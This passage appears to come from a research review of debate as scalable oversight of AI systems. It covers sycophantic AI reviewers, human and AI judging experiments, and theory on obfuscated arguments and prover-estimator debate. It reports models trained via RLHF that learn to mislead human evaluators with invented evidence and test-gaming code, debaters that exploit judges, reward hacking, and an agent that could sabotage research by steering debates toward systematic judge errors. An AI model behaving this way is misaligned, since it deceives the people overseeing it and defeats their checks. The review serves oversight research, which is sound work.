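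In some trials the challenge arrived as the next message in the conversation. In others the model saw both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one. The tested model's first answer was wrong in about half of the cases, and the challenger was then always right. The acceptance rates are therefore direct measurements of h and f, which conference records can't provide. Averaged over the eight models, they were:

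| How the model met the challenge | Accepted when right (h) | Accepted when wrong (f) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 |
| Follow-up, half the reasoning cut | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18 |
| Follow-up, answer only, formal wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 |
| Follow-up, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 |
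| Follow-up, brief informal objection | 58.8% | 38.1% | 21 |
| Follow-up, "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 |

The results support the first hypothesis. Models accepted 56.1% of fully argued challenges in conversation and 43.6% of the same challenges side by side. Moving the argument into a conversation raised h by 11 points and f by 14, so the extra acceptances were more often errors than corrections. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be chance.

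Challenges were also more effective when they included reasons, even reasons that led to the wrong answer. In the formally worded follow-ups, adding the full reasoning raised f from 16% to 45%, but it raised h by more, from 32% to 66%. The arguments evidently gave the models some help in telling right from wrong, which debate needs to work as oversight.

The evidence on casual language is harder to interpret. Models accepted 84.5% of challenges that consisted only of the assertion "The answer should be C", but only 24.1% of those that gave the answer in formal wording. Neither version contained a reason. However, the formal version included a request to weigh the new answer against the model's own analysis, while the casual version had no such request and could be read as an instruction. Some of the models may have obeyed the user without being persuaded.

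The eight models were DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, three versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Llama 4. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. The rates also varied widely. In conversation, GPT-4.1 accepted 24% of wrong challenges that included full reasoning, while Llama 3.3 accepted 80%.

### What happens when the advocate contests everything

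In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, every kind of challenge improved accuracy on average, because half of the original answers were wrong. A reviewer's criticisms may be right more than half the time, and an advocate chooses which ones to contest.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 criticisms and 20 are mistaken. In the ICLR 2024 rebuttals that Wu and colleagues classified, human authors defended or deflected on 43% of points. If authors contest 43 of the 100 criticisms, including all 20 mistaken ones, and the judge has the average rates for a fully argued follow-up, then

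mistaken criticisms dropped: 20 × 0.664 ≈ 13

sound criticisms dropped: 23 × 0.452 ≈ 10

If an AI advocate instead contests all 100 criticisms, as a system that never admits a weakness would, the judge still drops 13 mistaken ones, but it now drops 80 × 0.452 ≈ 36 sound ones. The extra errors arise because the advocate no longer concedes the points on which it is wrong. The judge is no worse than before, and each reply may be just as good.

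The number of mistaken criticisms is invented, and rates from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to reviews. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact values. The advocate gains by contesting sound criticisms whenever f is well above zero, and an AI system can write another rebuttal with almost no effort.

### Yielding too readily and anchoring

An anchored judge rejects many good challenges along with the bad ones, so h and f are both too low. If a judge yields too readily, both are too high. Either judge may be just as good at telling a right challenge from a wrong one.

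The two tendencies predict different results in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. In conversation, the model had already committed to an answer, so anchoring should have made it accept fewer challenges than when it saw the answer and the challenge side by side. Most models accepted more, which means the user's disagreement influenced them more than anchoring did. They may still have been anchored to their first answers, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 switched less often when it could see its own answer.

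The human anchoring trial used only true corrections, so it couldn't have detected a judge that gives in too easily. In a test with only false challenges, a judge that never changes its mind would get a perfect score.

The difference also matters when choosing a remedy. Telling an AI judge to resist pushback should lower f, but it will probably lower h too. Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting the disagreement to the model as a comparison in a new session. In their data, this lowers f by 14 points and h by 11, a modest improvement. It would be better to make the judge check the disputed fact. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge's instructions warn that a programmer defending their own code may be biased, and tell the judge to trace through the code itself.

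### AI reviewers before and after a rebuttal

AI reviewers make reasonable judgements of papers when nobody argues with them, though people still do better. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to review 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. Its three best single AI reviewers matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 68% to 72% of the time. Always predicting rejection would have been right about 55% of the time, and the average human reviewer matched the decision 84% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because the conference based its decisions partly on their reviews. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that AI scores correlate with human scores about as well as human scores correlate with one another, but human reviewers at ICLR agree so little that this is an easy standard to meet. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* found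 that AI reviewers' scores can also change when only a paper's wording changes.

Sahu and colleagues then added a rebuttal. An AI author read the reviews and wrote a reply that addressed the most severe criticisms, cleared up possible misunderstandings and sometimes proposed revisions. The AI reviewers could then respond and change their verdicts. If the replies had mostly corrected mistakes, the verdicts should have moved closer to the conference's decisions. They moved further away, as measured by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

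| AI reviewer's emphasis | Without rebuttal | With rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Experiments | 70.7 | 60.4 |
| Clarity | 68.2 | 63.0 |

After the rebuttal, the AI reviewers accepted more of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also more of those it had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, which fits the pattern. The study's design may have made it worse, because the same AI author wrote a competent rebuttal for every paper. At a real conference, some authors reply vaguely or not at all, which can reveal that a paper is weak.

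This still doesn't measure h and f for individual criticisms. The conference's decision is a noisy guide to a paper's quality, and the reviewers may have credited the authors with revisions that the AI had only proposed.

Newer models are also swayed by rebuttals. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 raised their scores for 81% of 100 ICLR papers after rebuttals that contained no evidence, and lowered none. Human reviewers raised 23% of scores at ICLR in 2025, although they used a coarser scale and often had evidence to consider. Some of the AI reviewers' criticisms were presumably mistaken, so not every increase was an error. But the rebuttals gave the models no way to tell which criticisms were mistaken, and scores rose as much for rejected papers as for the best ones.

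In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers rescored revised versions of human-written papers that they had all originally scored below 6. The scores rose, although the revisions addressed only 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed, so the reviewers may have given too much credit for partial repairs. However, the papers were chosen for their low scores, so regression to the mean could account for some of the rise.

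### Planted errors without a reply

A cleaner test would plant known errors in papers, have an AI reviewer look for them, and then let an author dispute its findings. No one seems to have published such a test, but parts of it exist. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations and other matters. AI reviewers also see an unaltered copy of each paper, so the study can count false alarms.

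Adding a rebuttal stage would make it possible to measure both probabilities. When a reviewer catches a planted error, an AI author would deny it, and f is the share of these correct criticisms that the reviewer withdraws. When the reviewer raises a false alarm, the author would explain why it is mistaken, and h is the share of false alarms withdrawn. Because real papers also contain errors that nobody planted, a person would have to confirm that each alarm was false.

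The experiment should count withdrawn criticisms and not rely on scores. In *PaperAnchor*, five planted wrong numbers together lowered AI reviewers' scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100, even though the reviewers usually noticed them. Deleting the same numbers lowered scores by almost as much. If an AI reviewer's score hardly falls when it finds an error, the score can hardly rise when an author persuades the reviewer to withdraw the criticism, so a study of scores alone would miss the persuasion.

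## Debate experiments in which the right answer is known

In debate experiments, researchers know the right answer to each question and decide which answer each advocate will defend. They can therefore measure how often judges accept true claims and how often they accept false ones, which nobody can do from conference records. In the main experiments with human judges, people chose the right answer about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. Judges did much better overall when the advocates quoted from a hidden story than when they argued about science or public health.

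### What accuracy reveals about a judge

In the standard design, a judge chooses between two answers to a question that the judge can't easily settle alone. The judge may not have read the long text that contains the answer, or may lack some skill or knowledge. In consultancy, one advocate, called the consultant, defends an answer that the researchers pick at random.

Suppose the consultant has the right answer in half of the sessions. In those sessions the judge gets the question right by accepting the claim, which happens with probability h. In the other half, the judge gets it right by rejecting the claim, which happens with probability 1 − f. So

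accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − f)

which rearranges to

h − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge who is right half the time is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, which gives an h − f of zero. A perfect judge has an h − f of 1.

Of the two imaginary reviewers who each raised 23 scores out of 100, the one with h = 0.70 and f = 0.03 would be right 83.5% of the time in this design, and the one who accepts 23% of claims whether or not they are true would be right 50% of the time. A few dozen sessions with each would be enough to tell them apart.

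In consultancy, accuracy alone doesn't determine h and f. A credulous judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.5 and a stubborn one with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1 both score 70%. To distinguish them, researchers have to report results for right and wrong consultants separately. In a debate, however, accepting one advocate means rejecting the other, so h is the accuracy and f is 1 minus the accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on what the judge knew beforehand. A judge who already knows the answer will score well even if the advocates are useless, so an experiment needs to measure judges' accuracy without advocates too.

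### Judges who could read the story

The first experiments of this kind found that arguments didn't help human judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that several later experiments also used. Most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for the right or the wrong answer in at most 500 characters and attached up to three excerpts from the text. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer.

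The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. They could all open the full story, and clicking on an excerpt showed it in context. Their accuracy depended a little on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 63–70% |
| Story and excerpts | 72–74% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 68–72% |

The excerpts helped judges, but adding the arguments didn't help further. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason, since judges usually finished in about a minute and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds also made almost no difference. But even two minutes is very little time for a 5,000-word story, so the pilot doesn't show what judges could do with ten minutes.

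The opposing arguments also didn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, allowed up to five minutes per judgement and kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and excerpts, 72.8% after also reading arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining when unsure, judges made fewer mistakes, but about as many with arguments as without.

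In both experiments, the judges could look in the story, which was a better source than the advocates. The later experiments did not give judges the story.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people argue about QuALITY stories that the judge never saw. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advocates and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. Software marked quotations as verbatim, so the judge could be sure that a quotation was real but couldn't check whether the surrounding text in the story changed its meaning.

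There was no time limit. The judge decided when to stop and received a score of

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

so continuing was worthwhile only if another round was likely to be informative. A judge who immediately answered "50%" would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Judges of consultancies were right most of the time, but the scoring rule punishes confident mistakes heavily.

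Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). For the consultancies, the formula gives

h − f = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so f is 0.40. If exactly half of the consultants were dishonest, h is 0.88. With only 96 sessions, the 95% interval for h − f runs from about 0.30 to 0.66. The judges clearly had some ability to tell true claims from false ones, but they accepted two in five false claims even though they could ask as many questions as they liked and knew that the consultant might be lying.

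The same judges also faced GPT-4 as a consultant. They accepted its answer 74% of the time when it was right (h = 0.74) and 13% of the time when it was wrong (f = 0.13). With a skilled human as the consultant, h was 14 points higher and f was 27 points higher. GPT-4 was bad at deception, and judges often detected it. It also debated poorly and kept repeating quotations. Judges did no better when two copies of GPT-4 debated (78% correct) than when one acted as a consultant (80%).

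The comparison between human debate and consultancy wasn't fully randomised. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, when the participants had more practice at judging and arguing.

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit with better AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The judges again couldn't see the story but could rely on verified quotations. Every transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether it came from one advocate or two.

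| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With a consultant, h − f was 0.56 for human judges but only 0.08 for language-model judges, which could barely distinguish a right consultant from a wrong one. Both kinds of judge did much better when an opponent argued the other side.

The 21 human judges had four weeks to work through 47 questions. Over the whole project, judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

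### Tasks without a text to quote

A story hidden from the judge suits debate well because an honest debater can often settle a dispute with one quotation. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer was right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. In three, the advocates could see an article that the judge could not, and a tool verified their quotations from it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the advocates. Most of the judges were weaker models than the advocates and could check an argument only by reasoning about it.

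Debate beat consultancy in every type of task, but consultancy is a weak benchmark. A consultant who is wrong half the time can easily do more harm than good, and the judge could have ignored the consultant and answered alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge AI arguments, also cites criticism of using this kind of consultancy as a benchmark.

When an article was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone. On text tasks with no article, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters. Judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they relied on any advocate.

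Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that defended the answer it believed, which is closer to how people use AI systems. On the text tasks without an article, the consultant picked the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would also score 84%, even though h and f would both be 1. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones when the advocate is usually right.

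In those cases the AI judges were about as likely to side with a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as with one who had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges rejected many more wrong answers but also more right ones.

The newest experiment with people used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 non-experts and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and there was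 no hidden text with verified quotations.

Judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). The consultancy result puts h − f at −0.03, but the percentages imply only about 80 judges, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.19.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below chance, and random guessing would have raised its score to about 50%. With about 92 judges, 57.6% isn't clearly above 50% either.

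Better evidence comes from two other groups, who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, about 59% of judges were right after reading a debate, which is hard to attribute to chance. That corresponds to an h − f of 0.18, compared with 0.76 for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

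Discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards. It had also failed to make the grant panels more reliable. When Carro and colleagues instead combined judges' separate answers by vote, groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges were given more weight.

Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). Both already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them less and had more chances to mislead them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others, which found that when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

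Carro and colleagues also put AI judges in panels and measured how often outnumbered judges gave up right and wrong answers, which the ACL records can't show. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels made up of different models, where they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. The researchers had told these judges what to believe about each topic, so real disagreements might play out differently.

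### When the judge has already given an answer

Reviewers have already written down a verdict when they read a rebuttal. The closest match to this situation is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each judge gave an initial answer, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advocates who cited sources and took questions, and then answered again. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

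Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. In 223 of the consultancies, the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer, as authors do in a rebuttal:

| Who was right at first | Sessions | Judge switched to the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 83 | 75% |
| Judge | 140 | 51% |

These percentages are h and f for an advocate who contests a verdict. The judges were more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one. But they started with more right answers than wrong ones, so the consultants corrected 62 mistakes and caused 71 new ones.

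If a share p of the initial verdicts is mistaken, an advocate who contests all of them improves accuracy only when p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f. In other words, p has to exceed

f / (h + f) = 0.51 / (0.75 + 0.51) ≈ 0.40

In these sessions p was 37%, just below the threshold. Reviewers and authors may have quite different rates. But if their rates were similar to those of these judges and consultants, rebuttals would do more harm than good unless at least 40% of the contested criticisms were wrong.

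Part of the gap between 75% and 51% may come from what the judges already knew, since a judge who starts with the right answer may have better reasons for it. So the gap probably overstates how well people could evaluate the consultant's arguments.

Compared with consultancy, debate mostly kept judges from abandoning right answers, an effect that seems to come from having an opponent. Judges who started out right but with little confidence switched to the wrong answer 12% of the time after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Those who started out wrong were about equally likely to correct themselves in either format, with no significant difference at any level of confidence.

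### Advocates that learn to win approval

Developers often train language models on human approval, so it matters a lot how h and f change as advocates get better at winning that approval. Khan and colleagues tested this by generating more versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer, while in debates it helped the side with the right answer more.

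Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, went further and trained the advocate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, usually through an automatic substitute for human ratings. One model answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it once with rewards that predicted the approval of people who had judged such arguments, and once with rewards that predicted the approval of ordinary chatbot users. Another model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on simple tests.

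People then judged outputs from before and after training. Those judging answers had three minutes and could read the full story. Those judging programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs (f) and how often they misjudged outputs overall, whether right or wrong.

| Task and reward | f before training | f after | All errors before | All errors after |
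|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models barely got better at the tasks. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than they would have been by guessing.

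The judges tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, at 558 seconds instead of 540. A version rewarded for being correct misled people far less, so training itself wasn't the problem. The models were small even for 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current systems.

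The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a check that lets a false claim through from one that a person carries out wrongly. Extra time helps a tired evaluator run the same tests more carefully, but to catch a wrong program that passes them, the evaluator would have to use the time to think of harder tests.

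Training models to argue against an opponent may make them more helpful to judges than training them to argue alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to debate with models trained as consultants. In a one-turn version, neither debater sees the other's argument, so a judge reads two independent arguments, one for each answer, whether they come from debaters or consultants. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training, but by halfway through they were more accurate with the models trained to debate, apparently because those models had learned to argue in ways that helped the judge.

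Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models to do tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task as intended. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

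### Opponent, evidence or longer reading

The four experiments that compared debate and consultancy before human judges gave strikingly similar gaps:

| Experiment | What judges could check | Limits | Before, or without an advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | Penalty for each extra round | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 900 words | 60% | 78% | 88% |
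| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | Three rounds | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | No hidden text or verified quotations | 100 words per turn | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Taken alone, the last gap could easily be due to chance, and the table leaves out the 2023 GPT-4 debates, where debate had no advantage over consultancy. But in each case in the table, accuracy was nine or ten points higher with two capable advocates than with one, even though the level of accuracy varied by 30 points.

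Having more to read doesn't explain the gap between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues gave both formats the same number of words, and in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Kenton and colleagues found that going from one round to three had no significant effect for AI judges, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

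Evidence probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges became less accurate when the quotations were removed and more accurate when they saw only the quotations, because the arguments had helped the side with the wrong answer. Most of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on quotations. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found, in a small sample, that people who based their verdicts on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate.

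But more evidence isn't enough if a dishonest advocate chooses it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74% for their AI consultants. An opponent knows where that evidence is and has a reason to quote it. In the rebuttal about tumour scans, an opponent with access to the patient list would have brought up the one criticism left unanswered.

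AI judges may not need the debaters to reply to each other. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, they did about as well after one round, in which both debaters wrote at the same time without seeing each other's arguments, as after three. Letting the second debater see the first one's latest argument made no significant difference either. Replies may matter more to human judges, since in a quarter of the mistaken verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

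None of these experiments randomly varied how long people had to judge a debate about a hidden text, so we don't know how quickly debate's advantage would disappear under time pressure. The judges who reached 88% spent at least nine minutes on transcripts of up to 900 words about a single question. At that pace, a NeurIPS reviewer would need about an hour to read the 6,000 words of rebuttal that one paper can generate, not counting the time to check any of it against the paper.

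## What debate schemes assume about the judge

In theory, a debate judge needs to read little, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one point that the judge can settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". But a refutation only works if the judge recognises it, so the claim also depends on the judge. Later versions of the theory address several weaknesses on the debaters' side but still assume that people rarely make mistakes an AI could learn to exploit.

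### Why one line of argument could be enough

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying to win a human judge's verdict. In one example, the judge asks where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. So far they have argued only about the passport. If Bob had had no reply, Bali would have lost however good its beaches or weather were.

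A debate therefore follows one branch of a large tree of possible arguments. If Alice's case has a flaw anywhere, Bob should steer the debate towards it. If he is a strong opponent and still loses on the point he chose, his loss is evidence for the rest of her case too.

This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half where it is. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

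Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters are perfect and the judge reliably checks simple steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks only one advocate's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge needs to inspect. For a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, the judge needs at most

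log₂(s) + 3 bits

or about 23 yes-or-no symbols for a million gates. A reviewer with 6,000 words of rebuttal to read would be glad of such a limit, but the proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never misreads a symbol.

Human judges are less reliable. Debate requires them to give up a belief when someone refutes it, but people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether time pressure makes this bias worse. Judges may also have to check steps that contain terms they don't understand.

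Perhaps the least natural requirement for a judge is to let one exposed flaw decide the debate. If Alice refutes one of Bob's two points, the judge may still side with him because the other point was emotionally convincing. The reviewer of the tumour-scan paper similarly let three good answers outweigh the missing fourth. Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They say experiments must establish whether people are above that level.

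### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can refute a lie only if he can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides its possible factors, up to its square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factor he needs to identify the false claim, and finding that factor would take far too long.

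Bob can only pick a range at random, and Alice then divides that range into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he is still on the false claim is

(1/10)⁵ = 1 in 100,000

The judge therefore almost always checks a true claim, and Alice wins. Accepting Bob's complaint that there is a flaw somewhere would not solve this, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about any long, sound proof.

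*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano wrote after running debates between people, calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. They don't think the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because Bob could explain the test, but they found less obvious cases in debates about physics. A dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. After enough of these steps, they have either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend the wrong answer easily. A reviewer who thinks a result is too good to be true, but can't say which of forty steps is wrong, has much the same problem as Bob.

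### Probabilities in place of a refutation

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't do better than pick a claim at random and say that Bob's 0.9 is too low. If the claim is true she gains 0.1, and if it is false she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

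0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

However, this also makes some honest arguments harder to defend. If Alice has a sound proof with ten essential steps, a dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one is false. He has rejected her conclusion completely, but each of his ten probabilities is off by only 0.1. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend so delicately on their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε satisfies

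P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ·ε

In the ten-step proof, changing each step by 0.1 is enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, so ρ is at least 10. If Alice instead argues from a large set of studies, two-thirds of which support her, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove her majority.

The guarantee for honest provers is weak. If the debate has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which would be a very weak training signal. The bound on the computation Bob needs also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

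In a comment on the announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been how to trust long, fragile arguments that happen to be honest, and this protocol rejects them.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since simplified the scheme. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to examine. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn her majority, so Bob objects and wins. If she says 66 of 99, at least 17 must be wrong for her conclusion to fail, and a randomly chosen supporting paper has about a one-in-four chance of being one of them. Ten checks would find at least one with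 a probability of about

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, relying on people's answers without using any knowledge of how they reach them. Evidence about how judges behave might therefore help to extend the theory as well as test it.

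Researchers have barely begun trying to train models this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about QuALITY stories. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that small scale wasn't the only cause. But their model had one billion parameters and sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

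### What a safety case would need to know about people

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, continue training it while it works, and argue that the agent's remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. A model that imitates human judges would decide the debates.

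Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong version of this argument yet, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to get. Random errors should average out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. If judges get a random 2% of questions wrong, the agent can't predict which lies will succeed. But if that 2% is always the same kind of question, the agent can learn to steer every debate towards it, and the judges could then be wrong almost every time.

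In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Bob could then overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions, so Alice would win only with arguments that hold up whichever answers he overrules.

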